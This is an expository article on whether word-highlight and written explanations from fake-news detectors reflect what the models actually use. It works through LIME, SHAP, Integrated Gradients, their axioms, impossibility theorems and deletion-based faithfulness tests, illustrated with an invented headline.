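# Whether explanations of LLM-based fake-news detectors are faithful to what the models use

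## What fake-news detectors do and what a faithful explanation of one would be

A fake-news detector is a machine-learning model that takes a news article, headline or claim and labels it as fake or real. Developers offer detectors as a way to sort online news because there is far more of it than fact-checkers can examine by hand. Many detectors also provide explanations in the form of highlighted words, selected sentences or a short paragraph of reasons. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what drove the model's output, and *plausible* if it seems like a good reason to a human reader. Readers can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but researchers have had to devise tests for faithfulness.

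### Kinds of detector

Nearly all current detectors are transformers, neural networks that split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding tokens. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the BERT family of transformers did well at classifying text but was worse at generating it, while the later chat models generate text fluently and can perform a task from a written instruction.

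BERT, RoBERTa and related models are *encoders*, which turn text into numbers rather than into more text. Developers make a detector by fine-tuning an encoder, which means continuing its training on labelled articles and adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (Patel, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT in this way. The encoder condenses the article into a vector **h**. A final layer uses weights learned in training to compute a score, z = **w**·**h** + b, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as the probability that the article is fake. The detector labels the article fake if this number is 0.5 or above. DistilBERT correctly classified about 97.7% of a set of COVID-19 headlines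 and short claims, and RoBERTa about 85.8% of the celebrity stories in a collection called GossipCop.

A large language model needs no such training, only a prompt. *MANTIS* (2026), a study of how rewording affects detectors, prompts the model to act as a fact-checking journalist and answer with one word, "fake" or "real". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can compare the probabilities of the two words, though some commercial services hide them. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models that were current in early 2026 for a label, a credibility score from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence rationale.

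Prompting is convenient but can be less accurate than fine-tuning. In the *MANTIS* tests, fine-tuned RoBERTa correctly labelled 89.9% of political news articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, while the best prompted model correctly labelled 81.1%. On GossipCop, BERT reached 74.8% and the best prompted model 60.6%. The PolitiFact test set held only 90 articles, and the comparison left out the leading commercial models, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

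A *verifier* judges a claim against evidence. *Explainability of Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Vallayil, Nand and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps as collecting evidence, selecting the most relevant sentences and predicting the verdict. The widely used dataset introduced in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and for the first two labels they also recorded the sentences that determined the label. Recent verifiers return more than a label. The one in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) produces a verdict, a stance and a confidence for each passage, a list of cited passages and a free-text justification.

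An invented headline will serve as the example from here on: "Shocking: tap water in Port Ellery causes memory loss, insiders say".

| Detector | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | The headline | Fake, probability 0.94 |
| Prompted language model | A request for one word, fake or real, and the headline | "Fake" |
| Verifier | The claim that the town's tap water causes memory loss, and a passage from the water authority's test report | Refuted |

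### Forms of explanation

An attribution method gives each word a score. For the Port Ellery headline the scores might be +0.41 for "Shocking", +0.22 for "insiders" and −0.03 for "Port Ellery", where a positive score means the word pushed the verdict towards "fake". Interfaces usually display the scores as shades of colour. Patel and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP, two post-hoc methods that compute scores after the detector has reached its verdict, and found high scores for words such as "shocking" and "hoax". *XFake* (Yang, Pentyala and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated an earlier detector that gave one political news item a 76% probability of being fake and highlighted words including "invited" and "Russia". To readers, "hoax" looks like a sign of a false story and "invited" does not, but this doesn't show which highlights match what the detectors used. Patel and colleagues call their explanations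 faithful but report no test of whether they are.

An extracted rationale is a piece of the input, presented without scores. For the encoder, it could be the words "insiders say". For the verifier, it could be a sentence from the report, such as "Monthly tests found no contaminant above the legal limit."

A written rationale is new text, such as "The story rests on unnamed insiders and cites no medical study." Unlike highlighting, it can mention something the article lacks. Organisers of fact-checking competitions have begun to require such text. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), which covers claims that combine pictures and words, requires entrants to justify how the verdict follows from the evidence.

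Whether a written rationale can affect the verdict depends on which the model generates first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes both orders. If the model predicts first, it draws a verdict y from p(y | x), where x is the input, and then an explanation z from p(z | x, y), so the explanation plays no part in producing the verdict. If the model explains first, it draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z). The explanation can then affect the verdict but need not, since p(y | x, z) could be the same for every z. In Lai's output format, the label comes before the rationale, so the written rationale could not have influenced the label.

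### How faithfulness and plausibility come apart

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. It describes plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

Suppose nearly all the real articles in a detector's training data opened with the name of a news agency and the fake ones did not, a pattern also found in actual datasets. The detector learns this cue. It gives the Port Ellery headline, which has no agency name, a probability of 0.94. Adding an agency's name to the front lowers the probability to 0.10, while replacing "Shocking" with "New" in the original headline lowers it only to 0.93. An explanation that highlights "Shocking" would satisfy most readers but would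 be wrong about this detector. The faithful explanation is that the text lacks an agency name, though hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to call a story false.

This difference can mislead anyone who relies on the explanation. A moderator who believes the highlight will expect the detector to catch the same hoax with an agency's name added at the top, but the detector will miss it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its criterion on this kind of prediction, arguing that a faithful explanation should make an observer better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs.

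Fake-news detectors respond to things other than the facts of a story. *MANTIS* used a language model to rewrite articles in a different style, emotional tone or promotional framing while keeping the claims, and two human reviewers agreed that 58 of 60 sampled rewrites had kept them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small prompted model, misclassified at least one of the three rewrites for 46% of the PolitiFact articles it had originally judged correctly. For fine-tuned RoBERTa, the figure was 17%. When a rewrite changes the verdict, an explanation that cites only the article's factual content leaves out part of what changed it.

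Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and anyone who searches hard enough will always find an input on which the two differ. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and set of inputs.

Language models may be biased towards plausible explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards the answers people prefer, could work against faithful explanations. This would fit with studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), in which readers often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

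### What agreement with human annotators measures

Researchers often grade an explanation by comparing it with one from a person. With FEVER, for example, they can count how many of the dataset's evidence sentences a verifier's extracted rationale contains. Sun treats this kind of overlap as a proxy for plausibility, because annotators mark what would convince them and can't see how the detector works. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if people understood the model well enough to mark its reasons, nobody would need the explanation. Annotators of the Port Ellery headline would mark "Shocking" and "insiders say", so the unfaithful explanation would score well and the faithful one would score zero.

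The two properties also diverge in measurements. Sun compared several kinds of highlight on complex reasoning tasks. Highlighting pairs of related phrases did best on most measures, but it showed a trade-off between agreement with annotators and one of the standard faithfulness scores.

Replacing human annotators with a language model does not make their ratings a test of faithfulness. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) used GPT-3.5 to grade a detector's explanations for misleadingness, informativeness, soundness and readability. It also used an automatic measure that compares the predicted label with the true one. Because the four grades reflect the impression an explanation makes and the fifth measure checks only the verdict, a detector could do well on all five with reasons that were fluent and sensible but wholly invented.

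Explanations that help people at their work aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model decided.

### Three questions about an explained verdict

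It helps to ask separately whether a detector's verdict is right, whether the stated reason is a good one, and whether the model used that reason to reach the verdict. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

A system can label a claim correctly without finding the correct evidence for it. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built in 2018 labelled 50.9% of claims correctly, but only 31.9% when it also had to provide the correct evidence. Roughly a fifth of all claims therefore received a correct label without the correct evidence.

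A good reason for a verdict may not be the reason the model reached it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition from the researcher Camburu, under which a correct argument for the answer exists independently of how any model reached it. The water authority's tests really do refute the Port Ellery story, and they would do so even if the verifier had ignored them and relied on the word "insiders". This difference also limits automatic checks on a verifier's reply. The program in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model assessed at least one passage as pointing the same way, with confidence of 0.6 or more. This catches replies that contradict themselves, but not replies in which the model chose the verdict first and fitted the assessments to it.

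A wrong verdict can still have a faithful explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress. Suppose someone copies a true agency report without its first line, and the detector calls it fake because the agency name is missing. An explanation that gives this reason is faithful, even though the reason is bad. The developer needs that explanation because it exposes a flaw in the training data that a more sensible-sounding one would have hidden.

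The third question also arises in research on detectors. To find out why some models labelled real entertainment news as fake, Lai coded 85 such errors by the rationales the models had given. In 34% of them the rationale treated claims about private life as unverifiable, in 25% it expressed distrust of entertainment journalism in general, and in 7% it did both. These percentages describe what the models wrote, and they explain the errors only to the extent that the rationales were faithful, which the coding could not establish.

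### Why every test has to intervene

Nobody has a list of a detector's true reasons to check an explanation against. Developers can inspect all of DistilBERT's roughly 66 million weights, but the weights aren't labelled with concepts such as "sensational wording". Sun therefore describes all existing measures of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions. Testers can instead change something and observe the effect on the output.

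Lai also did this, having 50 real entertainment articles rewritten as hard news. If a gossipy style caused the false alarms, the sober rewrites should have removed them. GPT-5.2 called 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake, while DeepSeek-V3.2 called 5 of each fake. These results count against style as the main cause, though not decisively, since the rewrites were also about 40% shorter.

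Researchers test explanations on the same principle. They delete the words an explanation highlights, or delete everything else, and record how far the model's confidence falls. They also check whether an explanation reveals a shortcut the detector is known to use. For written rationales, they remove or corrupt steps and check whether the verdict changes, or they alter the news item and, if the verdict changes, check whether the rationale mentions the alteration. Mathematical results also establish what the scores from some attribution methods guarantee for any model.

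Each intervention has its own problems. Deletion tests generally assume that the parts of a text contribute independently, and Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a large language model may answer from memory when the relevant words are gone. The output can also change when the text doesn't. Lai reran the same prompt on 249 real articles that DeepSeek-V3.2 had called fake, at a setting meant to suppress randomness, and 94 of them (38%) got the opposite label. The rate over all articles is probably lower, because these were all errors and many were presumably close calls. But testers still need to know how often a verdict flips without an edit before they can attribute a flip to the edit.

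## How word-attribution methods work and what their mathematics guarantees

To get word highlights for a fake-news detector, researchers usually use LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients, each of which returns one number per word. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, ran all three on the same two neural networks, which they had trained on political and world news articles of up to 750 tokens. The networks used architectures older than the transformer, but the methods work the same way on both. LIME and SHAP need only the detector's output for altered texts. Integrated Gradients also needs the detector's internal weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial model whose owner keeps them private.

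### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain a detector's output for one text, LIME finds a simple weighted sum, the *surrogate*, that imitates the detector on similar texts, and presents the sum's weights as the explanation. A surrogate may imitate the detector well on those texts even if the detector is too complicated to summarise as a whole.

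For the Port Ellery headline, the program first writes the text as a list z′ of eleven ones, one for each word. It then picks some of the words at random, deletes the others, and records the shortened text as a list of ones and zeros. It runs the detector on the shortened text to get f(z), the probability of "fake". After N such runs it has a table of deletions and outputs. Each row gets a weight

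π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D(x, z) is the distance between the original and the shortened text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally the program looks for the surrogate g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + wₙz′ₙ that makes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

as small as possible while using at most K words. The score of word i is wᵢ.

The user has to choose N, σ and K. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples in a timing test, while Siwek and colleagues used about 1,000 per article and displayed up to 20 words. A thousand runs of a small detector on local hardware take little compute, but with a prompted language model, explaining one headline requires a thousand separate requests. Deleting words is also a choice. In the original version for text, a zero removes every occurrence of the word and joins the remaining words, which may no longer form a sentence.

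The LIME paper describes two limits of the method. First, some model behaviour can't be described in terms of which parts of the input are present or absent. The paper's example is an image model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", and a detector that reacts to word order would be a similar case. Second, if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The paper suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled outputs and showing the user the result.

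In favourable cases, LIME can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

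### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula for SHAP from the theory of cooperative games, where the *Shapley value* divides a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are words and the winnings are the detector's output. Let v(S) be the output when the detector has only the words in the set S. The score of word i in a text of n words is

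φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i. The second bracket is the change in output when word i joins the words in S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those words come before it. So one can picture the words of the headline arriving one at a time in random order. The score for "Shocking" is the average change in the output at the moment it arrives.

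A detector normally can't read a text with words missing, so v(S) needs a rule for handling them. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over inputs that share the words in S. That average is hard to compute, so they approximate it by treating the words as independent. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that the most common implementation fills the gaps this way, using words from other examples, whether or not the resulting text is coherent. Siwek and colleagues instead hid the words outside S. These rules can produce different scores for the same detector and headline.

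Each additional word doubles the number of subsets that an exact calculation must cover. The eleven-word headline has 2,048 subsets, which a computer can run through. For a 750-token article, the number of subsets is 226 digits long. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey of this area, notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm stays fast as the number of features grows.

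In practice, then, SHAP scores are estimates. Kernel SHAP, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee proposed, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but gives a text that keeps |z′| of its n words the weight

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |z′|) · |z′| · (n − |z′|) ],

where C(n, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many words. They proved that a regression with these weights and no limit on the number of words recovers the Shapley values. For the eleven-word headline, a version with one word missing weighs 126 times as much as a version with five words left. A version with only one word left weighs just as much as one with a single word missing. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the original, whereas SHAP also depends heavily on how the detector treats almost empty texts.

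Siwek and colleagues limited SHAP to 100 partly hidden versions of each article to save time. For long articles, that is too few to hide most words individually, so those words' scores had to come from versions with many words hidden at once.

### Integrated Gradients

A *gradient* is the rate at which a model's output changes as one of its input numbers changes slightly. Computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass through a neural network, but it can miss a cue that the detector uses. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, when a detector is almost certain of its verdict, the gradient can be close to zero even for the words that led to that verdict.

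Their remedy is to add up gradients along a path. The user picks a *baseline* x′, an input that stands for the absence of any information, and the program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. The score for input number i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which accounts for the whole output.

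The path runs through the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent tokens. A token's score is the sum of the scores for each number in its embedding. The program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough for most networks, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. Siwek and colleagues used 32 to 50.

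The main choice is the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing every token's embedding with zeros. They acknowledge that this doesn't correspond to any real text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zeros naturally represent a word with no importance. Siwek and colleagues used a text made entirely of the padding token that fills up short articles. Neither baseline is a neutral news story, and most of the points between either baseline and the headline don't correspond to any text.

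### Two redundant cues

Suppose another detector reacts to two cues in the Port Ellery headline, "Shocking" and "insiders say". It gives a 0.20 probability of "fake" with neither cue, 0.90 with either one alone, and 0.95 with both.

Adding "Shocking" first raises the output from 0.20 to 0.90, a change of 0.70. Adding it second, after "insiders say", raises the output from 0.90 to 0.95, a change of 0.05. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.375. The phrase "insiders say" has the same value, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.75.

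Deleting "Shocking" from the headline lowers the output by only 0.05, from 0.95 to 0.90. A reader who took the word's score of 0.375 as a forecast would have expected the output to fall to about 0.58. The score and the drop are both correct, but they measure different things. The Shapley value divides the rise from 0.20 to 0.95 fairly between two interchangeable cues, while the deletion shows what one cue adds when the other is already there.

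A linear fit that weights all four versions of the headline equally also gives each cue 0.375, with a constant of 0.3625. It predicts 1.11 for the full headline, which is impossible for a probability, and misses each of the four outputs by about 0.16. A user who checked the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues advise, would see that something was wrong. LIME normally gives more weight to texts close to the original. With a weight of 1 for the full headline, 0.5 for each version with one cue missing and 0.1 for the version with neither, the score per cue falls to 0.18. As the last weight shrinks to zero, the score approaches 0.05. Changing σ can therefore move a word's score across most of the range from 0.05 to 0.375 without any change in the detector.

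Integrated Gradients requires the detector's output to be defined for cues that are partly present. The simplest function that fits the four outputs is F(a, b) = 0.20 + 0.70a + 0.70b − 0.65ab, where a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The gradient with respect to a is 0.70 − 0.65b, which falls from 0.70 at the baseline to 0.05 at the full headline and averages 0.375 along the way. In this example, the gradient at the headline equals the effect of deleting the cue, and the average, which is the Integrated Gradients attribution, equals the Shapley value. The attributions also depend on the baseline, and with one that already contains "insiders say", "Shocking" gets 0.05 and "insiders say" gets zero.

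The same Shapley values can come from detectors that behave quite differently:

| How the detector combines the cues | Neither cue | One cue | Both cues | Shapley value per cue | Fall when one cue goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is nearly enough | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 0.05 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Both are needed | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 0.70 |

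Deleting "Shocking" leaves the label at "fake" in the first two rows and changes it to "real" in the third, but nobody could tell from the highlights which row applied.

Redundancy causes a different problem when a developer retrains a detector. If two cues nearly always appear together in the training articles, the detector may learn to rely on either, so a ranking that changes after retraining may be faithful both times. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated in this way, no method can rank all of them by importance, reflect each trained model and still give the same ranking after retraining. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. Averaging the scores of 25 or more models brings the rate of reversals below 1%, but the average describes a group of models, while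 a moderator needs to know about the one in use.

### What the axioms guarantee

The formulas for SHAP and Integrated Gradients are justified by *axioms*, properties proposed as requirements for any reasonable attribution. Three of them matter most here.

*Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

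If the baseline is a collection of texts, the average output over them replaces f(x′). Lundberg and Lee call their version of completeness "local accuracy". Completeness also lets developers check the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the difference in output, and using more steps if the two don't roughly agree.

*Symmetry* means that two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same value as each other in both the input and the baseline. Completeness fixed the two cues' total at 0.75, so by symmetry each must receive 0.375.

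*Linearity* concerns models that combine other models. If a detector's output is the average of two networks' outputs, each input's score is the average of its scores for the two networks. So when a detector adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends only on its own effect.

Another axiom, *dummy*, gives an input a score of zero if the output never depends on it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists *implementation invariance*, which requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy it. Implementation invariance is reasonable if the question is how the output depends on the words, but it means these scores can't distinguish between two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways.

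Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with local accuracy and two other properties, *missingness* and *consistency*. Missingness gives absent features a score of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. The proof takes the rule for handling missing words as given, so the scores are unique only for that rule, and different rules lead to different scores.

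The axioms also do not determine which method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric method among those that follow a single path from the baseline to the input. They also note that the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, satisfies the same axioms. Their example is the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number throughout the path, while the Shapley value attributes 0.5 to each input. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

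Still, completeness and dummy guarantee that if exact Integrated Gradients gives a word a non-zero score, the detector's output depends on that word somewhere between the baseline and the text. The same is true of SHAP when it fills in removed words without regard to the other words, but not when it averages over inputs that share the remaining words. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work in which the averaging version gave large scores to completely irrelevant features.

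A detector can use a token even when the token's exact Shapley score is zero. For example, a detector might treat an unpaired quotation mark as a sign of careless writing, giving a headline a 0.30 probability of "fake" with both marks or neither, and 0.80 with only one. Each mark raises the probability by 0.50 in the half of the orderings where it is added before the other, and lowers it by 0.50 in the rest. Its score is therefore zero, although deleting either mark would change the verdict to "fake".

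A word can also get a non-zero score without being associated with whether a story is true. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results about *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the label but help a model to correct for noise in another input. Suppose that exclamation marks are common in false stories, but that some websites also paste excited readers' comments below true and false stories alike. A detector could become more accurate by lowering its estimate that an article is false when the article contains the word "comments", even though the word is equally common in both classes. Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give such variables non-zero scores, which *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats as a failing. But if the aim is to report what the detector uses, the score is right, because the detector uses the word.

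The agency-name detector described earlier poses a different problem because its cue is the absence of a name. The missingness property requires the absent name to score zero, and LIME gives it no score at all. The effect of its absence can appear only in the constant term or in the scores of words that are present.

### Why scores that add up need not predict

The eleven-word headline has 2,048 possible outputs, one for each subset of its words, and SHAP reduces them to eleven scores and a base value. Completeness is a single equation, which guarantees that the base value and all eleven scores add up to the detector's output for the full headline. The base value alone equals the output for the empty headline. For the other subsets, adding the scores of the included words to the base value gives the correct outputs only if the words act independently. In the two-cue example, adding one cue's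 score to the base value of 0.20 gives 0.575, but the detector's output for one cue is 0.90.

Even the sign of a Shapley value can mislead about how the output would change if a feature were removed. To compare SHAP with human judgement, Lundberg and Lee used a "sickness score" that was 2 for a patient with both fever and a cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is +1, which is a sensible share of the total, but removing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5. SHAP agreed with the way people divided the credit much better than the rival methods did. This was evidence of plausibility, since the participants judged how to share out an existing output and were not asked to predict a new one.

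In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) require a faithful explanation to have *agreement*, meaning that its scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated margin, and *validity*, meaning that training has prepared the model for the altered input. By this standard, the score of 0.375 lacks agreement if the intervention is to delete one cue, but has it if the intervention is to delete both cues and the user adds their scores. Anyone reporting a score therefore needs to state which intervention's effect it is supposed to predict.

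Deleting words at random also raises a validity problem. It can turn the headline into "tap in causes say", and the detector's response to that may have little to do with how it classifies intact headlines. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar objection to Shapley values, which depend on mixtures of the input and the baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data. The objection also applies to their own use of zero embeddings. Madsen and colleagues, whose laboratory trains models designed to be interpretable, conclude that the model must be trained on text with some words hidden.

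*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises a series of cases in which SHAP scores mislead about which features matter, across classification, regression and differentiable models. It recommends reassessing the most significant conclusions in publications that rely on the SHAP tool. How far this applies to a given paper depends on what the paper concluded. For example, a paper needs other evidence to claim that removing the word "hoax" would change a detector's verdict, though a claim that the detector's output depends on the word may still hold.

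### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) asked how much a user can learn about a model's behaviour from attribution scores alone. The user relies on the scores to choose between two descriptions of what the model does near a particular input. For example, the output might rise as a certain feature rises, or it might not change at all. *Specificity* is the probability that the user picks the first description when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that the user picks the second when that is true. Both are worst-case values over all the models that fit the true description.

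The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are.
- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

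Under these assumptions, every rule for reading the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No way of interpreting SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores is guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin, which reaches this limit with 0.5 for both.

A detector whose only input is the share of capital letters in a headline illustrates the proof. Suppose it outputs 0.9 for a headline with a share of 0.3, and 0.4 for the baseline, which has a share of 0. Completeness then fixes the score at 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Three detectors can produce these same outputs but behave differently near 0.3. As the share increases through 0.3, one detector's output might rise, another's might fall, and a third's might stay flat. Outside a small neighbourhood of 0.3, each output can follow a straight line to 0.4 at the baseline. All three detectors receive a score of 0.5, so we can't tell from the score how the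 output changes near 0.3. When the baseline is a whole distribution of inputs, the slope of the line outside that neighbourhood is adjusted until the average output has the required value. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model can be built as a sum of such one-feature functions.

For any attribution score and any two local behaviours the user might want to tell apart, there is a model that shows the first behaviour and another that shows the second, and both receive that same score. Models that behave identically near the input can also receive entirely different scores.

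A worst-case result doesn't show whether ordinary models are like the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case. They used the one-variable functions axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, which are too simple for the main theorem to cover. For suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 doesn't match the direction of the function there at least a quarter of the time.

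They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. One task was to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to determine whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

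None of the experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't transfer directly to word highlights. Embeddings vary continuously, so Integrated Gradients on a detector fits the theorem's setting fairly well, at least for questions about small changes in an embedding. But a word that is either present or absent has only two values, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend only to discrete features with more than a few. The table of three detectors shows a similar limit for word deletion, since the same set of Shapley values fits falls of 0.05, 0.375 and 0.70. Neither argument proves that a particular highlight is wrong, but together they show that a formula can satisfy the axioms without making its highlights a reliable guide to the detector's behaviour.

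In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion, that whether an explanation is informative depends on what the user already knows about the model. They start from all the models that the user considers possible, discard those that disagree with the observed prediction, and then discard those that would have produced a different explanation. An explanation is *informative* if this last step narrows down how the model might label a random sample of other inputs. By this definition, SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative when the user knows that the model's output changes slowly and smoothly. The proofs concern tabular data, but they suggest that a detector's developer might supplement highlighted words with evidence about how stable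 the output is under small changes. A developer can also deliberately build a model so that its attributions mislead.

### What escapes the theorems

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradients all correctly describe a linear model, such as a detector that adds up fixed weights for words. A fine-tuned transformer is not linear. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient can always determine whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, while complete and linear methods are not guaranteed to. This is of limited use for text, because replacing one word with another is seldom a small change. Their main theorem doesn't cover LIME, which is neither complete nor linear in the required sense, but being outside the theorem doesn't guarantee that LIME's explanations are correct.

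The most practical way out is to state one question and put it to the model. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the question of whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, for models whose output never changes faster than a known rate L. The tester tries n random values of the feature and reports an effect if any of them produces one. This test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

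1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bracket equals 0.6, and five trials detect a real effect at least 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features and the same values of L, δ and ε, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that reaching a sensitivity of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 model calls.

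Questions about words can often be answered with fewer calls to the detector. A tester can find out whether deleting "Shocking" changes the verdict on the Port Ellery headline by running the detector with and without the word, which takes two calls. Four calls cover every combination of the two cues and show which row of the table the detector belongs to. Testing the agency-name shortcut also takes two calls, even though no highlight could have revealed it. However, the tester has to think of the question first, and the answer holds only for the edit tested. Replacing "Shocking" with "New" may have a different effect from deleting it.

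## Tests that remove the highlighted words

Running a detector with and without one word shows only how that word affects the verdict on that headline. To grade an explanation method, researchers repeat the test over many articles, removing the words the method scores highest. If those words drove the verdicts, the detector's confidence should fall sharply when they are removed and stay high when only they are kept.

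### Four scores

Let f(x) be the probability that the detector gives to its original label for text x, and let S be the k words with the highest attribution scores. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in that probability when the tester removes S:

f(x) − f(x without S).

A large fall counts in the explanation's favour. *Sufficiency* is the fall when the tester removes everything except S:

f(x) − f(S alone).

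Here a small fall is good. Both scores depend on the choice of k. The *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC, depends on it less. The tester deletes words one at a time, highest score first, records the probability pᵢ after each deletion, and averages the falls:

AOPC = (1/m) Σ (p₀ − pᵢ), for i = 1 to m.

A method that ranks the most influential words first gets a higher AOPC than one that finds the same words but ranks them badly. The last score is the number of deletions, in the same order, needed to flip the label, and lower is better.

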